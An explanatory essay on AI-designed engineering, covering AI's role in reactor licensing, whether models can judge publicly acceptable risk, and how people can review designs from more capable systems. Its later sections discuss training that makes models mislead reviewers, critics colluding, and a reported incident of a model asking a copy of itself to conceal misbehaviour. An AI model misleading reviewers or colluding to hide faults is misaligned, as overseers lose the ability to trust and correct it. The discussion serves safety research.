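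Both sides have a point, because an application involves both clerical work and safety analysis. Software may well copy a pipe's diameter from an approved calculation into six chapters more accurately than a tired engineer. Explaining why a list of possible accidents is complete requires safety analysis. A model trained on old applications, most of them for water-cooled reactors, could get the hazards wrong in sentences that all sound right to someone who had read many applications. For a molten-salt reactor, which runs at close to atmospheric pressure, it might write at length about high-pressure pipes bursting and omit the risk of the salt freezing in the pipes.

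American rules already make the applicant responsible for giving the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, whoever or whatever drafted it. But this rule works only if the applicant's engineers can tell whether the information is complete, and a company that uses AI to save most of the writing time will be tempted to cut most of the time its engineers spend thinking through the analysis.

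The NRC's written questions to applicants could provide some evidence on who is right. If AI-drafted applications drew more questions about missing or inconsistent analysis than others of similar complexity, the critics' case would be stronger. Fewer questions would be harder to interpret, because a regulator working to an 18-month deadline may have had less time to find gaps.

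## Whether an AI can judge what risk society accepts

Even if an AI system listed every hazard of a reactor and gave each the correct probability, a regulator would still have to decide whether the people who live nearby should bear the remaining risk in return for the electricity. That decision also depends on what people value and who has the right to decide for them, which can't be determined from a list of hazards.

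### Estimating a risk and accepting it

ISO Guide 51, which provides guidance for writers of safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Calling a design safe is therefore a claim about both the size of the risk and whether people should tolerate it. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, points out that a design can meet a numerical risk limit without gaining public acceptance.

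In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) distinguish hazards and their probabilities from statements of risk and from governance, which engineers often conflate with them. A statement of risk arranges uncertain harms so that someone can act on them. In governance, institutions use such statements to allow or forbid something. Troxell and colleagues defend the rigorous calculation of probabilities, but argue that no probability can show how much loss is tolerable.

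Evidence that an AI estimates risks well doesn't show that it can judge which ones people should accept. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), language models estimated the probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks to within 6% of human experts' figures on average. The agreement was encouraging, although some of their estimates implied that AI would help attackers less with a harder task than with an easier one. Even if the models had agreed perfectly with the experts, a government would still have to decide how much ransomware a country should tolerate.

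### Values inside the estimate

Estimating a risk involves value judgements, as does deciding whether to accept it, so it is difficult to leave the estimate to an AI and only the decision to society.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists judge what risk is acceptable whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

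Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and let others act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that to report a probability, a scientist has to accept that the evidence supports that number.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that the problem starts earlier, when scientists record their data. Her main example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer may lead regulators to restrict a chemical that is safer than it looks, while counting none of them may leave the public exposed.

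The AI-proposed lamp bracket raises the same problem. Suppose a city has seen no failures in 100 unit-years. It could report a yearly failure rate of 0%, the observed rate; about 1%, by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record (1/102); or 3%, the highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. All three calculations are correct, but the first is more likely to understate the danger and the last to overstate it. Reporting only one of them, as an AI system might, therefore involves a judgment about which error is worse.

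Someone also has to choose which harms to count. Troxell and colleagues give the example of a chemical store, which an analyst could treat as an explosion risk, a threat to groundwater, a source of slow poisoning, or a trigger for failures at neighbouring sites. All four descriptions are reasonable, but each would lead to a different risk estimate. A formal proof also requires this choice, because a person has to decide which harms its specification rules out.

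None of this makes risk estimates arbitrary, because physical facts, such as whether a bolt is brittle, don't depend on anyone's values. A practical remedy is to have the AI list the choices that most affect its result and repeat the calculation with the alternatives. A regulator might then find that a plant passes only if the analysis ignores illnesses that take 20 years to appear.

### How societies have set limits

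In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour, an approach known as revealed preferences. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their monetary benefits. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than those imposed on them. Starr also distinguished the risk to an individual from the risk to society, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that the two often conflict.

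Starr's method assumes people accept the risks they live with, but they may not know about a risk or may have no affordable way to avoid it. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the participants thought many of the existing risks were too high.

The Oregon survey also asked about the qualities of each risk. Two groups of qualities stood out, dread (how uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal the risk seemed) and how new or unknown the risk was. In later work, Slovic reported that members of a civic group ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of the 30, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ranking mostly followed the number of deaths in a typical year.

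More recent studies support the importance of dread but suggest that the pattern of qualities varies between risks and between people. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 possible dangers on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. A single combination of qualities, mostly related to dread, correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought the dangers were. In *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third group of qualities for half of the risks. *Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues* found that people with different cultural values attach different qualities to the same hazard,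 such as nuclear power.

A regulator shouldn't simply copy these perceptions. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes how people consistently see useful technologies as safe and dangerous ones as useless. Many technologies are both useful and dangerous, so people may be relying on a general feeling about each one. But Troxell and colleagues argue that public concern often contains information missing from a death count, such as whether anyone asked the people at risk or whether they trust the plant's owner. Someone who objects to an imposed risk may therefore have estimated its probability correctly.

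Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public when someone else imposes the risk. It regards a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the risk has to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner must keep reducing it until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

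To compare cost with safety, governments put a value on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million. The value describes small changes in risk for many people. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The American figure comes mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, while the British figure, roughly £2 million, comes largely from surveys.

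Suppose an AI-proposed chemical plant would expose each of 500 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is 500 × 40 / 100,000 = 0.2. A blast wall that removed this risk would be worth 0.2 × £2 million = £400,000 but cost £1 million, so it would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under the British rule, the owner must still build it unless a cost of 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. The factors mentioned in British discussions of the rule range from 2 to 10, with higher ones for greater dangers. The owner would have to build the wall if the factor were 3, but not if it were 2. With the American value of a life, the wall would be worth building without any extra factor.

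An AI could do this arithmetic for every plant in the country, but it could not work out the right factor from the plant's drawings, because the factor represents how much more the public's safety should count than the owner's money.

### Two designs with the same expected deaths

Regulators sometimes also limit how often an accident may kill many people at once. Suppose an AI system proposes two designs for a plant. Each year, design A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills one person, and design B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 100. The table compares them under two possible limits, where N is the number of deaths.

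| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an accident (N) | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of the accident per year | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Highest chance allowed by 0.001/N | 0.001 (just met) | 0.00001 (just met) |
| Highest chance allowed by 0.001/N² | 0.001 (just met) | 0.0000001 (exceeded 100 times) |

Both limits resemble criteria that have been used in practice. Britain has used one that is usually read as proportional to 1/N, while Dutch guidance for hazardous sites has used one proportional to 1/N².

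The case for the steeper limit is that 100 deaths in one town do more damage than 100 deaths in different places and years, because they might overwhelm the hospital, close the main employer and leave a school without half its pupils. The case for the other limit is that each death is just as great a loss to the person who dies and to her family, whether or not others die on the same day.

The steeper limit can also lead to more deaths. A design C with a 1 in 5 million chance per year of killing 100 people would have expected deaths 50 times lower than design A's. But C's risk is twice the steeper limit and A meets it, so a regulator who applied only this limit would approve A and reject C.

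The answer changes again if people consider the risk to each individual. If design A always endangers the same neighbour, her chance of death is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit for the public. Under design B, each of 100 neighbours has a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year. Design A would fail the limit on individual risk, and design B would fail the steeper limit on large accidents.

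A and B have the same expected deaths, so expected deaths give no basis for choosing between these limits. An analyst could give large accidents extra weight, for example by multiplying each probability by N^1.5 instead of N, but the choice would then depend on the exponent, which somebody would have to pick.

### How closely models agree with people

An AI might still be able to predict which limit the public would choose, because text seems to contain a lot of information about public attitudes to risk. Hussain and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. They fitted a statistical model to people's ratings of some risks, then used it to predict the average ratings of others. Embeddings from a single text model explained 68% to 72% of the variation in these averages. Ratings of the nine qualities explained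 82%, and adding data on which words people associate with each risk raised this to 91%.

These were good results for software much simpler than today's chatbots. But the ratings measured how risky something seemed, not whether people accept it. Someone can consider motorcycling very dangerous and still want it to be legal. The predictions were also averages, so they could not show how many people disagreed.

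Gaps have been much larger in tests where models weigh costs and benefits. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six language models a published survey about cleaner rivers and lakes. Each model had to advise a household whether to vote for a policy that would cost the household between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. Economists use such surveys to value things that nobody sells, and Britain's value for preventing a death also came from this kind of survey.

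The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, sensibly recommended fewer policies as the tax rose and valued a large region at least as much as the local river basin inside it. But at a household income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times those of the people surveyed, and Terra's about six times. If a regulator overvalued preventing a death by a similar factor, the £1 million blast wall would look worth building on cost alone.

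The surveyed people's values may not be right, and there might be good reasons for a model's higher values. Alexander and Kling say their tests can show that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. Even if its values are justified, though, a model whose values are several times the public's does not represent the public. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) also reports systematic differences between published human values and those implied by models' choices for travellers.

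The errors don't all go in one direction. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing who had chosen between gambles. Both models were more cautious than the people, and their predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing were worse in Chinese than in English. But *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models rated computer security risks lower than human experts did. A regulator therefore couldn't correct AI judgements by making them all bolder or all more cautious.

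### Whether the answers are stable

A judgement about acceptable risk should not depend on how the question is asked, but older models' judgements often do. When Alexander and Kling used a yes-or-no vote, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended paying $3,000 a year every time. When they asked for the highest tax the household should pay, its typical answers for the same policies were between $575 and $1,650, even though this household had a higher income. Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high when it reasoned before naming a figure as when it gave only a number. The two newest models did better on the vote but did not take this version of the test, so it is unclear how they would respond to such changes.

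Other research suggests that the problem is common. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers change with the order and labels of the options. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares two ways of getting a model's estimate of a group's opinions. One reads the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, and the other asks it to state the percentages. The two methods can give different results for which answer is most common.

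Models do show some consistency. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested stayed relatively cautious or relatively bold across very different tasks. The best-known evidence of consistent values comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues described 500 possible states of the world and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two states they preferred. Larger models contradicted themselves less, and the chance of preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x fell below 1% for the largest.

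An AI's values can be consistent and still be ones that almost nobody would defend. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied a trade of about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly. The questions allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so a model couldn't say that the lives were equal. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, which should cancel a habit of choosing the first. Even so, choices between short descriptions may not predict how a model would compare two factories.

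Mazeika and colleagues fitted the value of N lives with a logarithmic curve, on which going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. Applied to the two plants, such a curve would make design B's 100 deaths much less than 100 times as bad as design A's one. The limit of 0.001/N² treats them as 10,000 times as bad. The experiment didn't cover accidents, but the gap shows how strongly a hidden assumption about how harm grows with the number of deaths could affect the choice of design.

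Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' values became more alike as the models grew larger, probably because their training data overlapped. A second AI system may therefore be no more independent when judging values than when reviewing designs.

### What happens to disagreement

People disagree about risk, and a single answer from a model can't reflect all of that disagreement. In "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of American groups in Pew Research Center surveys and found that the models represented some groups much better than others. According to "Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions" (2026), the mismatch persisted even when the researchers told the models to answer as members of a particular group.

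Those models are long out of date, but a lack of variety remains a problem. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and compared their answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question. The middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Models released since March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones. Kauk asked how likely the risk was rather than whether to accept it, but the result suggests that a panel of 241 AI systems could report a consensus that human experts do not share.

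Researchers have tried to restore the variety by telling a model to answer in the role of many different people, such as a 60-year-old farmer or a student in a city. They call these answers a silicon sample. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), such samples kept on average only about 24% of the spread of opinion in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs.

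This loss could hide a large minority from a regulator. Suppose people rate a plant from 0 to 10, the average is 6, and anyone who rates it below 5 opposes it. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, about 34% of people oppose the plant. A simulated public with the correct average but only 24% of the spread would have a standard deviation of 0.6, and about 5% would oppose the plant.

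Matching the share of people who give each answer isn't enough either. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked at each person's whole set of answers. With all six models they tested, some real people in two American surveys had no similar simulated respondent. In the main tests, the models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the human totals. A regulator could not rely on such a sample to learn whether the people who fear a plant are also the ones who would live beside it.

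Models predict people's answers more accurately when they have better information about each person. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which models used two-hour interviews with real people to predict those people's survey answers. The models matched the answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey. However, researchers who conduct such interviews could also ask people about the plant directly instead of predicting their answers.

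### Predicting approval

Societies can't hold a public debate about every bracket or pipe, so engineers and officials make most of the judgements about acceptable risk. They may have little in common with the people at risk, and public hearings attract those with free time or a strong interest. The argument for using AI is that a model trained on millions of people's opinions might represent the absent majority better than officials or hearings do, and could do so for thousands of designs before anyone spent money on them.

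Eric Drexler made a proposal of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He suggested training AI systems to predict human approval and disapproval from news, fiction, law, court records and video, which show how people react to what others do. Members of the public could also try to fool these systems with difficult cases, and developers could train them on their mistakes. Other AI systems would then use the predictions as common-sense limits on their plans.

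Such a model could work as an early filter for an AI that designs chemical plants. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 layouts, and one of the cheapest puts a gas vent beside a school. The expected harm may be low enough to pass every numerical limit, but a model of approval could predict that parents would object. If the filter wrongly rejects a layout, the company loses one candidate out of 1,000, and people can still reject any layout it wrongly accepts.

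Drexler recognised that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event itself. The model might predict that people would hate a poisoned river but fail to predict that a certain valve would poison it. He thought that criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He also wrote that models for general use would have to account for the diversity of people's preferences. Silicon samples still represent that diversity poorly.

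A search could also exploit errors in the approval model, just as optimisers exploit errors in physical simulators. An AI that tries thousands of plant designs and descriptions may find that predicted approval rises when a "waste lagoon" is renamed a "settling pond". Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the approval model out of the search and using it only to check the results, and by asking real people about some of the selected designs.

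The deeper objection is that predicting consent, however accurately, does not obtain it. A surgeon who is 95% sure that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. By agreeing, the patient gives the surgeon permission she didn't have before, and the patient could instead refuse for reasons nobody foresaw. People who live near a proposed plant can also bargain, for example by accepting it on condition that the owner pays for air monitors or closes it after 20 years. Predicting whether they would accept the original plan gives them no chance to propose such conditions.

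Defenders of prediction can point out that officials already accept risks for people who never agreed to them, and that requiring everyone's consent would stop almost all building. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. They want developers to justify the trade-offs in a safety case and get them accepted by the people affected or by their representatives, such as regulators.

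The reply shows that individual consent is too strict a standard. Unlike a prediction, however, representatives got their job from the public through a legal process, and people can question them, appeal against their decisions and vote out the government that appointed them. A legislature could use the same process to adopt a limit such as 0.001/N² and let an AI check designs against it. The legislature would then have authorised the limit, whereas nobody would have authorised one that the AI chose because it predicted that people would like it.

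Predicting what risk people would accept is easier to justify when they can't be asked. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would probably want, and no one can consult the people who will live above buried nuclear waste in 500 years. Even in these cases, someone accountable should decide how much weight to give the prediction.

### Asking people directly

The main alternative is public deliberation, in which a group of ordinary citizens studies a decision, questions experts, discusses it and makes a recommendation. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery so that the group resembles the population.

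South Korea used this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The government paused construction while 471 citizens studied material from both sides and met for three days. In the first survey, about 37% wanted to continue, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors, and about 53% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. The government followed the recommendation and resumed construction.

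A model trained on opinions from before the meetings might have predicted the first survey well, but it would have had little basis for predicting what the undecided third would think after three days of argument. The citizens also held two separate views that a single score for the acceptability of nuclear power would have merged.

Deliberation has weaknesses. With 471 people, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points even if the sample is random. The organisers can influence the result through their choice of experts and material. The process is also too slow and expensive to use for individual parts. It is better suited to setting rules for a whole class of designs, such as how much extra weight to give to accidents that kill 100 people. Engineers and AI systems could then apply the rule to each plant.

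Troxell and colleagues argue that affected people should take part in the analysis before it is finished, because they may know of harms the experts left out. They also want the analysis to cover who bears the harm and who benefits, how harm builds up over time, whether people agreed to the risk, and the kinds of harm nobody can yet list. Experts would still lead on technical questions.

AI could make such deliberation better informed. Participants comparing designs A and B could ask it how each result would change if the accident were ten times more likely, or if the analysis counted injuries. An AI could also translate the safety case into everyday language and find the assumptions two experts disagree about. In an experiment that Google DeepMind published in 2024, an AI system wrote statements that groups with different political views could endorse, and participants preferred them to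 statements by human mediators 56% of the time. This is evidence that AI can help people express common ground, but not that it helps them make better decisions.

An AI that answers everyone's questions can influence everyone in the same direction. Organisers could limit this by offering systems from different developers, publishing the answers, and having experts on both sides correct them.

Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly. They created profiles of imaginary citizens from American census data, had the model simulate the assembly's preferences, and adjusted another model to match them. They report that this reduced the adjusted model's political bias, including in situations it had not seen in training. The method may be useful for adjusting a model's values, but the result has none of the authority of a real assembly because no citizens took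 part.

### Testing whether an AI tracks the public

A convincing test would ask about decisions on which the public's views do not yet exist in any training data. Researchers could run it in five steps:

1. They write 100 cases about new designs. Some come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the neighbours share the benefits, or whether one accident kills 100 people or 100 accidents kill one each.
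2. The AI predicts what share of the public, and of each main group, would accept each design. The researchers lock these predictions away.
3. Two separate representative samples of 1,000 people answer the same questions.
4. A third group answers after several days of deliberation.
5. The AI and some of the people answer reworded versions, for example with "1 in 100,000 a year" in place of "99.999% safe each year".

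The difference between the two human samples shows how accurately an AI could match the public. If half of the public accepts a design, two samples of 1,000 people will typically differ by about 2 percentage points by chance. An AI would be tracking the public's judgement well if it came close to this accuracy for the whole population and for each group, and if rewording the questions changed its answers no more than it changed people's.

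The researchers should also compare the AI with simple methods, such as a formula based on the nine qualities of risk. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases, which they were unlikely to have seen in training. Some models matched people's average behaviour well, but none predicted the spread of quantities bought better than a baseline that ignored differences between the experiment's conditions. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* describes similar precautions for a study of 125 countries, including comparisons with statistical models and checks for memorised survey results.

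The paired cases would be the most informative part. An AI could predict most answers by learning that people dislike nuclear waste and like hospitals, but to predict the pairs correctly, it would have to estimate how much people care about control, fairness and large accidents when everything else is equal. If it predicted the ordinary samples well but not how people in the deliberating group changed their minds, a regulator could use it to anticipate first reactions, but not to replace the discussion.

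Researchers would have to repeat the test regularly. The 2011 Fukushima accident changed attitudes to nuclear power in several countries within weeks, and a model trained on earlier opinions would have kept predicting the old ones.

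## Designs from systems more capable than their reviewers

Most checks on a design rely at some point on a person who can recognise a mistake. Someone has to notice that a shear force is too low, that a hazard is missing from a list, or that a test doesn't resemble real use. If an AI designer is much more capable than its reviewers, they may be unable to follow its design in the time they have, or at all.

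The designer's training can make this worse. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding output that people approve of or that passes tests. This rewards good designs, but also bad designs whose faults the reviewers miss. In a 2024 study led by Jiaxin Wen, people judged a language model's answers before and after training of this kind. Nobody had asked the model to mislead people, and the training did not make it better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 for programming problems.

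Suppose 10 of every 100 designs have a serious fault, and reviewers normally catch nine of the 10. They then accept 90 sound designs and one faulty one. If training has steered the AI towards faults that people overlook, and the reviewers catch only two of the 10, they accept eight faulty designs. Testing the same reviewers on human-made designs would not reveal this drop in detection.

### Whether checking is easier than designing

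Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that people can't inspect the output of a very powerful AI system and tell whether its consequences will be good. He was writing mainly about plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, not about brackets. His argument has these premises:

- The system searches among options that people would never consider, so they can't check all the possibilities behind its choice.
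- Its output takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand.
- The output is valuable because it uses facts that people don't know. If they could foresee all its effects, the system would be weaker than they are in that field.
- A system that understands its situation can choose output that misleads its reviewers.
- A single mistake could kill everyone, so people can't learn by trial and error.

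Yudkowsky gives the example of showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century. That person could not tell why the air would come out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws unknown at the time. They could still build one and feel the cold air, but they would not learn from this that leaking refrigerant might damage the ozone layer.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. His reply rests on different premises:

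- In almost every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.
- People would not have to check alone. An AI supervisor can learn from the same data as the AI that makes the plans, and can even be part of the same network, so it should have similar abilities.
- The supervisor's main task is to give a low score to any action that the planning system itself knows people would reject on reflection.
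- Researchers can study many of the likely failures in weaker systems, before a failure would be catastrophic.

Christiano accepts that this could go wrong if the supervisor's evaluations are not good enough, or if a system behaves well in training and pursues other aims later. He has worked on cases where the planning system has learned a fact about the world that the supervisor does not use in its answers.

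The researcher John Wentworth guesses in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that his views differ from Christiano's mainly on how easy it is to check work. Checking is easier than doing the work in some everyday cases and harder in others. Anyone can confirm in a minute, with one multiplication, that 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,022,117, although finding those factors takes longer. But a programmer who writes her own code can stick to methods she understands, while someone who checks a contractor's code for security holes has to deal with whatever the contractor wrote and rule out every possible attack.

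Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree more deeply about the AI supervisor. Christiano expects its abilities to grow with the planner's, and asks why training would improve one and not the other. Yudkowsky thinks a capable supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because people would then have to judge whether the supervisor's output was honest. The two also disagree about how much warning people will get before a mistake they can't correct.

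### An adder and an electricity market

Suppose an AI system proposes a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. The complete specification of its logic is that the output must equal the sum for every pair of inputs. Testing all 2⁶⁴ pairs at a billion a second would take about 585 years, but a program can prove that the circuit always gives the same output as a simple, well-understood adder. Tests alone are a poor substitute for this proof because they can miss rare faults. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers wrongly, and Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would trigger the fault.

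Reviewers can check the adder without retracing the search that found it, even if that search was far beyond human ability, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes. They still have to consider the physical chip, since the Sussex circuit used effects that no logic diagram would show. They can address most of these effects by allowing only standard components and testing the chip at different temperatures and voltages. For this design, Christiano is right that checking is easier than finding, even without help from an AI reviewer.

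Suppose an AI proposes new rules for a country's electricity market. Nobody can write a complete specification, because nobody can list everything that a market must not do. The results depend on generators, traders and households, who will change their behaviour once they know the rules. If bills go up after five years, economists may disagree about whether the rules or the price of gas caused the increase.

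Human reviewers have missed serious flaws even in designs by people no more capable than themselves. In 1996 California's legislature unanimously approved a new electricity market. In 2000 and 2001 wholesale prices rose sharply while most retail prices stayed capped, and some traders exploited the rules. The state suffered rolling blackouts, and one of its largest utilities went bankrupt.

AI reviewers might have helped, for example by playing thousands of traders in a simulation and looking for profitable loopholes. Finding one loophole is probably easier than designing a good market, which supports Christiano's view. But failing to find one would not show that there were none, and the simulation would depend on assumptions about how people behave.

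Neither claim holds for every design. Checking is easiest when people can state all the requirements, few of the design's effects depend on how people respond, and mistakes can be reversed. Most engineering falls between the two cases. A reader's comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that complex physical objects, such as air conditioners, may be much harder to validate than mathematical proofs.

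### Limiting what the designer knows

Another approach is to change the AI designer so that less depends on the reviewers. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) starts from a hard case in which AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, nobody understands how they work inside, and companies will use them anyway.

His method separates knowledge from the ability to learn. Developers would ask an AI system to produce the smallest system that can still learn a wide range of subjects. Facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest system should contain few of them. The developers would then teach each copy one narrow subject, keep a record of what they taught it, and restore the copy to a saved state after each job so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge.

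An appendix applies this to engineering, with a different specialist system for each task:

1. A program that can chat and sketch discusses the requirements with the engineer.
2. A specification generator turns them into a formal description of the physical task. An explainer translates this back into ordinary terms and points out requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet.
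3. Design generators propose candidates, with the help of a catalogue of earlier solutions.
4. Evaluators score the candidates against physical limits and performance criteria, using a separate simulation service.
5. The engineer sees the results with an explanation, and can change the requirements and start another round.
6. A curator program adds new and successful designs to the catalogue, ideally in a general form with adjustable dimensions.

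The parts of the system that do the engineering never interact with people. A design generator trained on beams and heat but not on language would have little basis for predicting what persuades a reviewer. It could still exploit a fault in the simulator, since optimisers do this without any information about people.

Drexler does not claim that these methods guarantee safety. It may be very hard to judge how much a system can infer from what its developers taught it, and several safe specialists could form a dangerous system when combined. He also sees no sharp boundary between the reasoning needed to design a circuit and that needed to plan a strategy.

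The industry has since done nearly the opposite. The language-model agents that now redesign stents and brackets were trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which presumably includes a lot about how engineers review designs. Developers would have to build a different kind of system to get the protection Drexler describes.

### Separating proposals, criticism and action

In a later essay, Drexler describes an "open agency model", which allows for general models and relies on dividing the work between them. People state a goal and a budget, and several different models propose plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use this advice to choose one. Separate agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with its own limits on time and money, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

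Eric Drexler thinks a single agent is often fine for a narrow task like driving, but he has larger projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares dividing such projects among many AI agents to the way organisations send spacecraft to the Moon, where no single person understands everything.

To set rules for the electricity market, the government might ask five models for proposals, have other models search each proposal for loopholes, and try the chosen rules in one region. Ministers would not need to think of every option themselves, and they could examine a written plan, whereas a single agent might act on a plan without disclosing it. Starting in one region would help with mistakes that people can see and undo, but not with irreversible harm.

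Drexler suggests that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. Reviewers can apply this rule to plans they can't follow, but it also favours models that are good at explaining. If ministers choose the most convincing of 50 plans, they may end up with the one whose weaknesses are hardest to see, so the arrangement depends heavily on the critics finding those weaknesses.

### Shared errors and collusion

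Several critics, like several versions of a program, are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each of three critics misses a serious fault 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But suppose none of them can recognise 5% of faults. Each critic's error rate can still be 10%, but all three now miss about 5% of faults, 50 times as many, and adding a fourth critic would hardly help. Evidence that large models from different companies often make the same errors suggests the second calculation is more realistic.

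Critics might also detect a fault and not report it. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently capable systems could make agreements with each other that people can't take part in, and that a critic could then approve a dangerous design in return for something that furthers its goals. On this view, setting AI systems against each other stops working when they become capable enough.

Drexler replies in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that colluding systems would need a shared improper goal. Developers can make this unlikely by giving the systems opposing roles, training them differently and restricting how they communicate. He also thinks a system trained to do a bounded task well has no built-in reason to care about its own survival or the power of AI systems in general.

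There is some evidence that AI systems can attempt to collude. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wrote that the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour (METR, 2026). These incidents involved copies of one model, so they are weak evidence about whether a differently trained critic with an opposing role would have helped, but they are another reason not to use copies of an AI designer as its critics.

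Engineers can partly measure both shared blind spots and collusion by planting known faults in designs and recording which critics report them. This would reveal shared blind spots only for the kinds of fault that engineers know how to plant, and collusion only if the critics could not tell the planted faults from real ones.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that if a superintelligent system held public authority, checks such as accountability and the power to correct the system would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it. This is political theory rather than evidence about engineering, but the argument could also apply to engineering designs. If nobody can understand a design, the hazard analysis, the choice of tests and the safety case all become less reliable at once. A load test or a computer-checked proof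 would be less affected because its result does not depend on anyone understanding the design, although someone still has to choose the right load to test or property to prove.

### How much AI critics help

Experiments show that AI critics can help people find faults. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it raised fewer false alarms than the model did alone and found about as many bugs.

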